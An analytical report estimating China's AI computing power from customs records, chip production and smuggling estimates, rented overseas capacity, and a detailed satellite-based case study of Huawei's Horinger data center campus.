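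Tan and colleagues write that many listed companies are entering the business because of the stock market, since the projects earn thin returns. Shares in Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer also known as Zhipu, rose 37% on July 21, 2026, after Bloomberg reported that the company had completed a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips (Chang 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). Shareholders therefore have a reason to tell reporters about a company's successes, though this doesn't show that anyone exaggerated.

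"Completed" probably referred to the buildings and power supply. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) also describes the site as finished, but The Standard's *Zhipu AI's stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese-chip-powered data center* reports that only part of it was operating. Filling a gigawatt of IT power would take about 720,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to the 812,000 AI chips of all types that Huawei shipped in 2025, according to Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2*. Z.AI could also have bought chips from other Chinese companies, but it is very unlikely to have filled the site by July.

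The retellings also differ on the only chip count. The Standard says Z.AI has built or operated several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but does not say that any are at the new site. Xataka says the company has installed at least 10,000 chips there. If those chips are 910Cs, 10,000 of them would draw about 14 MW, or 1.4% of a gigawatt. The Standard gives no location, which an analyst would need to find the cooling equipment.

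No company has confirmed that DeepSeek's Ulanqab data center project exists. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that reports about the site had relied on unnamed sources since July. According to those reports, the site might start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web could not give the number or model of the chips. Other accounts put the order at at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, but Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* notes that neither Huawei nor DeepSeek had confirmed the order.

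Many outlets carried DeepSeek's reported plan to use 160,000 Huawei chips, which can make it look better supported than it is. TechNode, Hardwareluxx and Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* all draw on Bloomberg, so they count as one source. The people who spoke to Bloomberg may have been describing only an opening bid in a negotiation with Huawei.

At the power per chip implied by Epoch's forecast for 950DTs at Horinger, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would need about 300 MW of the planned gigawatt. The other 700 MW or so would be for chips that nobody has publicly identified. Even the first 160,000 could take more than a year to arrive. Outlook Business reports that shortages of advanced memory and other parts could limit Huawei's output of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and Huawei has other customers besides DeepSeek.

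## Trade records, chip supply and national totals

Trade and production records rarely show which building a chip is in, but they help estimate the maximum number of chips across all buildings. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China had about 650,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs. At roughly 1.4 kW each, they could use about 900 MW of IT power. If companies had announced 2,000 MW of halls running on 910Cs by then, more than half of that capacity would have been empty, unfinished or filled with other hardware.

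### What a customs record contains

Exporters and importers declare goods under numbered product codes. Heading 8471 covers complete computers, and 8473 covers their parts. Nvidia puts its AI servers under 8471.50 and its separate accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Taiwan, a major exporter of AI servers, publishes totals only for the four-digit headings. The same figure therefore includes both budget laptops and top Nvidia servers, as TrendForce (2025) points out.

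Records of individual shipments are more specific because they can name the buyer. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total, or about 26 chips at $25,000 each. These records don't show which building the chips went to, and the companies may have resold them. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined trade data with six months of government records. It counted only chips the documents mention explicitly, and concludes that its count is almost certainly too low.

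An analyst can match imported chips to data centers when somebody inspects the sites. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion. Nvidia then cataloged the servers at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted to China but allows that none of them may have gone there. They could have been in a warehouse or waiting for a building to open.

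### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

The best-known series of this kind covers Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives a total of $6.45 billion for January to April 2025, more than in all of 2024. February accounted for $627 million and March for $1.96 billion. The customs heading covers every kind of computer, not only the GPUs named in the headline.

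An analyst estimates the number of chips by dividing the trade value by an assumed price per chip, which includes the chip's share of the server's price. Epoch's list of smuggling cases gives several prices that server makers charged. In two cases involving older chips, the price was about $25,000 per chip. Servers in the largest case, about half of them with newer B200s, cost about $31,250 per chip. Megaspeed's missing chips, about four-fifths of them B200s, work out to $34,000 each.

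| Assumed chips | Price per chip | Chips in $6.45 billion | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | $25,000 | 258,000 | 258,000 |
| Half B200s | $31,250 | 206,000 | 364,000 |
| Four-fifths B200s | $34,000 | 190,000 | 421,000 |

For the same dollar value, a higher price means fewer chips but more computing power, because a B200 costs less per unit of computation than an H100. The chip count falls by about a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the number of H100-equivalents (H100e) rises by more than 60%. An analyst who knows only the dollar value can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

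All three rows also assume that the whole $6.45 billion went on AI servers. The growth of the series suggests that most of it did. A 3,400% rise since March 2023 implies a monthly figure of only about $56 million at that time. If Malaysia kept buying ordinary computers at that rate, they would make up less than 4% of the four-month total. Their true share is probably higher, because a country building data centers also buys more ordinary servers and storage.

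The series shows only what Taiwan sent to Malaysia, and some servers may have gone on to another country. For a national total an analyst has to calculate:

chips that stay = imports + domestic production − exports

If smugglers take a server out of Malaysia without declaring it, this calculation leaves the server in Malaysia's total.

### Two countries' records of the same trade

China's customs office recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch describes the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling. At the prices and mix of chips in its largest smuggling case, that amount would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e.

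Smuggled chips can appear in Chinese statistics even though the exporter has a reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

Import and export records can also disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to a Chinese company, China may record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Singapore. Import values also normally include freight and insurance, but these account for only a few percent. Analysts can't tell from the gap which servers were smuggled and which were rerouted, and the gap excludes any that entered China without a declaration.

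### China's total, counted from supply

Aqib Zakaria made the supply estimate for ChinaTalk by adding up four sources of computing power.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
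| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their revenue and much of what they sold was designed only for China. These imports include about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, but they equal only 224,000 H100e. Zakaria notes that H100e understates the H20's usefulness for answering users' requests, which benefits from the chip's high memory bandwidth.

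Huawei's chips make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies. Nine smaller makers supply the rest, led by Alibaba's chip unit with 470,000 chips, equivalent to 70,500 H100e. Zakaria is less confident in the Chinese chips' advertised performance than in their number. He does not subtract chips that have burned out.

The interval for the total is probably too wide. ChinaTalk's range almost exactly matches the sum of the four lower ends, about 1.75 million, and the sum of the four upper ends, about 4.8 million. For the true total to be at either end, all four estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a 90% interval would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million. Zakaria himself is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude, which is much wider than either interval.

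Excluding rented capacity, about 1.8 million H100e are physically in China. That is 9% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch estimates the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Epoch later estimated from customs and production records that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The agreement between the two estimates of China's share is some evidence that they are right, but it is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch.

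### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ a lot, partly because analysts disagree about what limits it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It calls these assumptions "very aggressive" and says the 2025 figure is double the highest public estimates. But SemiAnalysis and Xataka both put the 2025 figure slightly above 800,000, so the assumption for that year looks about right.

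SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, will have the capacity to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of them for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of silicon dies a year. But a finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, and China makes little of it, so Huawei's output could stay far lower even if SemiAnalysis is right about the dies.

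Epoch AI bases its forecast on that memory. It expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 99, consistent with Epoch's forecast that Huawei, without foreign memory, could produce around 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Epoch expects less than 4% for 2026. Even with its aggressive assumptions, the Council gets 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027.

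The two therefore nearly agree on how far Huawei is behind Nvidia, the question that matters most in the debate over export controls. The number of chips matters more for China's own total, because an extra million 910Cs would add about 760,000 H100e, or over 40% of the capacity ChinaTalk counts inside the country.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk treated each of those chips as one H100e and added 312,000 for 2025. Epoch estimates 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

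Epoch estimates the same quantity in two ways. One starts from twelve known cases of diversion, in which chips left the legal supply chain. These cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch reduces this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up for undiscovered cases. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the total, but the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Without the discount for false allegations, the total would be about 350,000 H100e if they had found 80%, and 2.8 million if they had found 10%. Epoch's median from this method is 530,000 H100e.

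Two uncertain cases, Megaspeed's missing chips and the Supermicro indictment, account for almost 90% of the 282,000. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the alleged $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the total went there.

The other method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying these ranges gives anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. Such extremes are unlikely in the simulation, but its interval for both years runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e, with a median of 700,000.

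ChinaTalk and Epoch disagree less about the number of chips (378,000 and 466,000) than about their computing power, because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s. These estimates can also change quickly with the news. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies can legally rent chips that American law forbids them to buy. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is $80,000 per chip, more than twice the purchase price of about $34,000, presumably because the rent also covers power, buildings and staff over several years. An analyst who knew only the value of the deal and divided it by the purchase price would have estimated 35,000 chips.

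Zakaria calls the rented capacity "the mother of all uncertainties". He assigned ranges to known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then added a multiplier for unreported deals. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead estimated upper and lower bounds. She attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025 to companies that might rent them out. After subtracting what leading American AI developers use and making further deductions, she gets an upper bound of 9 million. Her lower bound, from reported deals, is 670,000. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate, but nobody has published the cloud companies' records.

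Long communication delays do not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk argues that they probably do. Training needs fast links between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers who start the run can be thousands of kilometers away. A reader of the ChinaTalk article made this objection and suggested that China's restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

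### The same total from demand

The day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who started from what Chinese AI systems do. The two men did not compare results until both had finished. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, in four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running continuously.
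2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works about 2,336 hours a year, so training needs another 128,000 H100e, for a total of 558,000 after rounding.
4. Only 20% of China's whole stock is in use at a given moment, so the stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

Corvino admits that many of his inputs are guesses. For example, he puts Chinese business use at 40% of the American level and assigns 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial systems, the figure he trusts least. For training, he starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50%, because he suspects that Chinese developers underreport.

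The last step affects the total most. With 10% in use instead of 20%, the total is 5.6 million, and with 30% it is 1.9 million. Corvino considers that whole range plausible, so almost any supply estimate between 2 and 5.5 million would have seemed to confirm his result.

The last step also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or between training runs. By his figures, about 271,000 chips are working at an average moment, 237,000 for users and 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half his estimate. His estimate of 2.8 million requires assuming that four-fifths of China's chips are in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of regular service.

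The two totals also may not measure the same thing. Corvino describes his total as the chips China has bought, but more than a third of the chips in Zakaria's total are ones that Chinese companies rent. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's supply estimate is 1.8 million.

So the close match is mostly a coincidence, though the demand estimate makes a total of, say, 20 million look very unlikely. Both authors allowed for the possibility of coincidence, and Corvino wrote that they might both be wrong in ways that cancel out. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later said the two approaches had "converged" on 2.5 to 2.8 million, which makes the result sound firmer than either article did.

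Readers raised two official Chinese figures that support different conclusions. One, cited in a comment on ChinaTalk, was a government claim that Chinese systems process 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. At the rate Corvino uses for American business customers, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would require 7.3 million H100e running continuously, about 31 times his figure. Either the rate is far too low for typical use, or the official count includes many tokens that take little computing, or Corvino has missed a great deal of demand.

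The other was a government speech that put China's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside the country. This may be a better check than the demand estimate, but the speech's figure would mean that capacity doubled in six months or that officials had changed what they count. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official total of 788,000 petaflops for June 2025 and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037,000 for the end of the year.

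### Chips supplied and sites seen

If analysts know roughly how many chips exist, they can estimate how many are in data centers they haven't found. Epoch AI compares the total computing power in its database with its estimate of worldwide chip sales. On November 6, 2026, it put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. In September, when the database had 86 sites, the figure was 44%. Coverage grows slowly as the database expands because chip makers keep delivering more chips.

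There seems to be no published coverage figure for China alone, but three large sites give a rough minimum. Epoch estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger has 81,000 H100e and VNET's at Ulanqab has 123,000. Globaia's *Datacenter Buildout*, which reproduces Epoch's data, lists about 213,000 H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, or some 32,000 H100e. The three sites total 236,000 H100e, about 13% of the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch's true coverage of China could be higher, because its research includes other Chinese sites such as Huawei's Wuhu campus, or lower, because China has acquired more chips since ChinaTalk's count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese computing power as a lower bound for similar reasons.

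The share probably varies widely by type of chip. If VNET's campus is full of 910Cs, it and Horinger hold about 267,000 of them, or 41% of the 650,000 in ChinaTalk's count. That percentage would be lower with Huawei's 2026 output included. Zhangbei has about 14% of the H20s that Nvidia sold to China. The share could be close to zero for smuggled chips, since Epoch doesn't assign them to particular sites.

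Several ordinary explanations could account for most of the missing computing power. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. China legally bought about 217,000 H100e of A100s, A800s and H800s by late 2023, and many of those chips are probably in older data centers. Other chips may not be installed yet, since Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery. The supply estimate may also be too high, in which case part of the gap doesn't exist.

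Small sites may hold the largest part of the missing 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* reports that China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, and that companies and local governments with little expertise put many of them in scattered, low-quality data centers. Strider and SCSP cite a Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. If the missing chips were spread evenly over 250 sites, each would have about 6,300 H100e. At about 2 kW per H100e, each site would need about 13 MW, which is small enough for outside analysts to overlook even if no one tried to hide it.

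But the comparison can't rule out a large secret site. A hidden gigawatt campus with Huawei chips would hold about 500,000 H100e, well within the missing 1.6 million. Ten such campuses would exceed that gap, even if ChinaTalk's estimate were too low by half.

### DayOne's campus in Johor

Analysts may find and measure a site without knowing which country's total it belongs in. The fifth-largest AI data center by power in Epoch AI's database is in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. Epoch's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that it has 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100e, seven times as much computing power as Horinger. DayOne, which runs the campus, has its headquarters in Singapore. Epoch believes the chips are Nvidia H100s and B300s but lists their owner as unknown.

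Epoch counts 50 MW in two buildings on the campus at the end of 2024, 240 MW in six buildings by January 2026, and 473 MW in ten by October. The middle four buildings may have opened before January 2026, because Epoch has only two sharp images of the site and judged from how complete the buildings looked that they were running. Those four buildings hold about 248,000 H100e. At the prices in Epoch's largest smuggling case, the servers would have cost about $4.4 billion, more than two-thirds of the value of what Taiwan sent to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025. This one legal campus could have taken most of the servers in that surge, though they may have gone to other sites.

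All 584,000 H100e would count toward Malaysia's total by location, and many might count toward China's by user, but they can't yet be assigned to anyone by owner. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. ByteDance has made a $2.5 billion deal for chips in Malaysia through a foreign cloud company, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. The most important item in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity is a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle. Epoch's entry for DayOne's campus doesn't name any users, so the entry doesn't establish whether that cluster is there.

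*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of the largest systems, gives the same warning about its own national shares, because many of the machines can be used remotely. If Chinese companies rented the whole DayOne campus, which is outside China, they could use about a third more computing power than ChinaTalk counts inside the country.

They would also have less control over it than over chips at Horinger. Malaysia could cut off the power, and the cloud company could end the contract. The United States could attach conditions on remote use to its export licenses, which Carnegie says it has not done so far. The rented chips belong in an estimate of which models Chinese companies can train this year, but it would be safer to leave them out of an estimate of what China could still run after a break with the United States.

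## A worked case: Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites with a public estimate that covers every step from cooling equipment to chips. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published it on November 6, 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. He estimated that the campus had 170 MW of IT power in three working buildings in August 2026. According to Xataka, these buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, with a combined peak performance equal to that of 81,000 H100s.

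| Step | Seen in images | Taken from documents | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the buildings | Dense cooling in two of three zones | News of a ceremony in October 2023 | Halls with weaker cooling hold no AI chips |
| Estimate capacity | Cooling towers, substation, generators | Product specifications behind the cooling formula | The formula fits Huawei's towers |
| Date the openings | Fan artifacts, vapor, cars, a crane | A completion notice for Building 2 | A building reaches its normal load as soon as it shows signs of running |
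| Allow for empty racks | Nothing | An occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole district | Huawei's halls are as full as the district average |
| Count the chips | Nothing | Estimates of Huawei's sales, and its specifications | Nearly all the chips are 910Cs, at about 1.56 kW each |

The images stop helping after the third step. Everything from 76% occupancy onward depends on documents and assumptions.

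### Two zones out of three

Crews began clearing the West, South and North zones on October 8, 2023. According to the coordinates in Globaia's copy of Epoch's data, all three lie within a rectangle about 4.7 km by 1.4 km. The first phase was to have six buildings, which Epoch numbers 1 to 3 in the West Zone and 4 to 6 in the South Zone. Epoch leaves out the North Zone because the cooling there is too weak for AI work.

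That exclusion is reasonable but less certain to be right than it would be in the United States. Huawei's racks draw far less power than Nvidia's, so a hall full of Huawei chips stands out less from an ordinary hall. If Huawei has spread some AI servers thinly through the North Zone, the estimate is too low.

### 286 MW and the electrical equipment

Epoch AI's cooling formula gives a total of 286 MW for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5. Multiplying this by 76% gives 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW of IT power that Epoch expects once all four are running. So the 286 MW must be IT power with every rack full.

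Xataka reports that Epoch compared the 286 MW cooling estimate with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Substations and generators also have to power the cooling equipment, so their ratings normally describe facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the substation could support 217 to 253 MW of IT power and the generators 164 to 192 MW. Both ranges are below the cooling estimate, even though 286 MW falls between the two original ratings.

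Several things could explain this. Epoch may already have converted the electrical figures to IT power. The campus may have another power supply, or its cooling may need very little electricity, although a peak PUE of 1.06 would be extraordinarily low. Huawei could also have installed spare cooling towers, in which case the formula overstates the capacity.

The electrical evidence fits the later figure of 216 MW much better. At the same range of peak PUE, four buildings at 76% occupancy would need 259 to 302 MW in total, just within the substation's rating. This assumes that the substation serves only these four buildings. If it also feeds the North Zone, less power is left for the AI halls. The estimate of 286 MW also looks very unlikely to be a large underestimate. At twice that capacity, the servers alone would need almost twice what the substation can supply.

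### When the buildings opened

Epoch AI's opening dates for the buildings changed a great deal in two months. When Globaia copied the database on September 4, 2026, Epoch still assumed that each building started running three months after its structure was complete. By November, Epoch was relying on visible signs of operation instead.

| Building | Opening date in September's data | Opening date in November's data | IT power in September's data | IT power in November's data |
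|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 1, 2025 | June 11, 2025 | 48 MW | 42 MW |
| 4 | July 1, 2025 | May 12, 2026 | 48 MW | 45 MW |
| 2 | February 1, 2026 | December 22, 2026 (expected) | 55 MW | 46 MW |
| 5 | July 1, 2026 | August 18, 2026 | 92 MW | 83 MW |

The effect is largest for March 5, 2026, a date for which Epoch had an image. In September, Epoch believed that three buildings with a combined 150 MW had been running that day. In November, it counted only Building 1, with 42 MW. The later reading is better supported because only Building 1 had vapor above it. But the two readings differ by a factor of 3.6, which is more than the largest error Epoch considers possible in its cooling formula.

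The new dates are probably a little late. Each is the date of the first image with convincing signs of operation, so the building may have opened at any time since the previous image. That gap is 68 days for Building 4 and 98 days for Building 5. Epoch lists no observations between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026.

Building 4 also gives reason to doubt the three-month rule. In February 2025 it was complete except for several cooling towers, yet Epoch saw no convincing signs that it was running until May 2026, more than 14 months later. Building 1 took at most three and a half months. Epoch still applies the rule to Building 2, counting from the local government's completion notice of about September 23. The resulting estimate would be about right if Building 2 starts up as quickly as Building 1 did, but much too early if it takes as long as Building 4.

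These revisions cut the estimate of running IT power from 242 MW to 170 MW. Most of the drop (46 MW) comes from Building 2, which Epoch no longer counts as running, and the rest comes from new power estimates for the buildings. The September data include nothing on occupancy, so Epoch had probably assumed full halls. If so, it raised its estimate of the halls' capacity by 18% and then subtracted 24% for empty racks.

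### Occupancy

The occupancy correction lowers the three working buildings from about 224 MW to 170 MW. The 76% rate covers the whole Horinger New Area, where other companies also have data centers. China Daily describes one owned by China Mobile, a telephone company, with a peak capacity of 6,700 petaflops. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, it's equivalent to about 6,800 H100s, a twelfth of Epoch's estimate for Huawei. Because the owners differ so much, the area's average is weak evidence of Huawei's own occupancy rate.

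Huawei's halls might be fuller than average, because Huawei makes the chips and can give its own campus priority, or emptier, because two of the three buildings are new. The estimate for Building 5 is the most doubtful. Epoch counts the building as 76% full from August 18, the first day it saw the building running, but operators usually take months to fill a hall.

### From 170 MW to 113,000 chips

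Epoch infers the type of chip from Huawei's earlier sales. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, before 910Cs became the majority in 2025. The 8,000 910Bs at Horinger are therefore probably in Building 1, which would have received its chips in early 2025, around the changeover. Epoch's figures support this, since they give Building 1 less computing capacity per megawatt, at about 450 H100-equivalents (H100e), than the next two buildings, at 480 to 490.

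The 105,000 910Cs would be about 16% of the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. That's a believable share for one of Huawei's main campuses, but it doesn't confirm that the chips are there.

In the September data, dividing 241.8 MW by 154,747 chips gives 1,562.5 W per chip, the same as in a 384-chip Huawei system drawing 600 kW. Epoch probably used that value, and it also fits the November estimate. At that power, 105,000 910Cs need 164 MW, which leaves 6 MW for the 910Bs, or about 740 W each. That is plausible because a 910C is roughly two 910B processors in one package.

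This also explains why Epoch AI gets 17% more computing performance per megawatt at VNET's Ulanqab campus than at Horinger, even though it assumes nearly the same chips. Its Ulanqab figures imply only 1,364 W per chip. This lower power and the absence of 910Bs together account for the whole difference. VNET's customer may use more power-efficient servers, but satellite images show no sign of this. More likely, Epoch assumed different power figures for the same chip at the two campuses.

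Epoch AI calculated the published capital cost of $6.4 billion by multiplying IT power by about $38 billion per gigawatt, the rate it uses for every site regardless of chips or country. The cost therefore can't be used to check the 170 MW figure or to infer what Huawei paid.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the August 2026 result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. The factor of 1.4 for cooling comes from Epoch AI, which finds that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within that factor of the true value.

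| Assumption changed | IT power | H100e | Change in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Epoch's estimate) | 170 MW | 81,000 | |
| Cooling capacity is 1.4 times higher | 238 MW | 113,000 | +40% |
| Cooling capacity is 1.4 times lower | 121 MW | 58,000 | −29% |
| Every rack is full | 224 MW | 107,000 | +32% |
| Building 5 is still empty | 87 MW | 41,000 | −49% |
| Building 5 holds Ascend 950s | 170 MW | 64,000 | −21% |
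| Each 910C draws as little power as at Ulanqab | 170 MW | 93,000 | +14% |
| All the chips are 910Cs | 170 MW | 82,000 | +2% |

The estimate depends most on whether Building 5 is in use, because that building accounts for half of the total. Some of its fans were turning, so it's unlikely to be empty, but crews also run fans during tests. If it were half as full as Epoch assumes, the campus would have about 61,000 H100e.

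The cooling formula's low case is easier to believe than its high case. With 1.4 times as much cooling capacity, the four buildings could run 400 MW of servers, far more than the 304 MW substation could supply.

The split between 910Bs and 910Cs barely changes the total. Newer chips would change it more, and Building 5 opened late enough to have some. Huawei was already selling the Ascend 950PR in 2026, and the 950 series does less computing per megawatt than the 910C, at least by the figures that Epoch uses for Building 6. The total would therefore be lower if Building 5 had 950-series chips instead of 910Cs. Nvidia chips would raise it (170 MW of H100s would come to about 117,000 H100e), but Huawei has little reason to fill its own campus with a competitor's smuggled products.

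Several assumptions could be wrong at once. If the occupancy estimate is typically off by 20% and power per chip by 15%, and these errors are independent of the error in the cooling estimate, the 80% range widens from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.6. The wider range runs from 51,000 to 129,000 H100e. The 20% and 15% are guesses, and the range leaves out the chance that Building 5 was mostly empty.

### Seven percent of Colossus 2

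Epoch's headline comparison is with Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in its database. The Russian article *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 1.11 million H100e, using Epoch's data. By that figure, Horinger has 7.3% of Colossus 2's computing performance. Even if all the upward changes in the table were true together, Horinger would still have only about 175,000 H100e, or 16% of Colossus 2's total.

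Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger, more because of its size than its chips. It has about 5.6 times the IT power, and its chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. With equally efficient chips, Horinger would still have only about 200,000 H100e. The two sites alone therefore don't support Xataka's conclusion that China's bottleneck is chips and not electricity.

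A chip shortage could explain why Huawei built a smaller campus, as well as the empty racks and the long wait for Building 4. But weak demand or ordinary construction delays could also explain them. The estimates of Huawei's total production are much better evidence of a shortage than anything visible at Horinger.

### The projection to early 2028

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2028. Building 2 would add 46 MW and 23,000 H100e, and Building 6 would add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e. Together they would roughly double the campus's IT power but raise its computing performance by only 74%.

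Of the two additions, Building 2 has much stronger evidence, since it is already built and its cooling is in place. Epoch AI could see little more than a construction site at Building 6 in August 2026, so its estimate relies on reports that the building can hold 100,000 accelerator cards and will use Ascend 950s. Epoch assumes these will be the 950DT version and applies the 76% occupancy rate, which gives about 76,000 chips. It then calculates the building's power, 135 MW, from the number of chips, whereas for the other buildings it calculated the number of chips from the power. Once the cooling equipment is installed, analysts can use it to check the 135 MW estimate.

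The projected opening date of February 17, 2028 is based on the average of two construction times. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, while a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. The slower pace alone would put the opening in about May 2028 and the faster one in November 2027, so giving an exact day makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

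Chip supply is a bigger doubt. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, wanted 200,000 Ascend 950s to train a leading model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He put Huawei's total capacity for the year at 750,000 and expected the shortage to last at least three years. The 76,000 chips for Building 6 would be about a tenth of that capacity. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would compete for the same chips, and TechNode reports that the site's schedule depends on Huawei's production. Huawei can supply itself first, but it then can't sell those chips. If Building 6 got half the expected chips, the campus would reach about 284 MW and 122,000 H100e.

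Higher occupancy could instead raise the estimate. If every rack in all five buildings were full, it would be about 460 MW and 186,000 H100e.

The campus would also need more electricity. Even at a peak PUE of 1.2, 351 MW of IT power requires about 420 MW in total, well above the substation's 304 MW. So if Huawei intends to fill Building 6, new transformers or another substation should appear before the building opens. If neither does, that would be a reason to lower the projection, unless the 304 MW turns out to refer to IT power.

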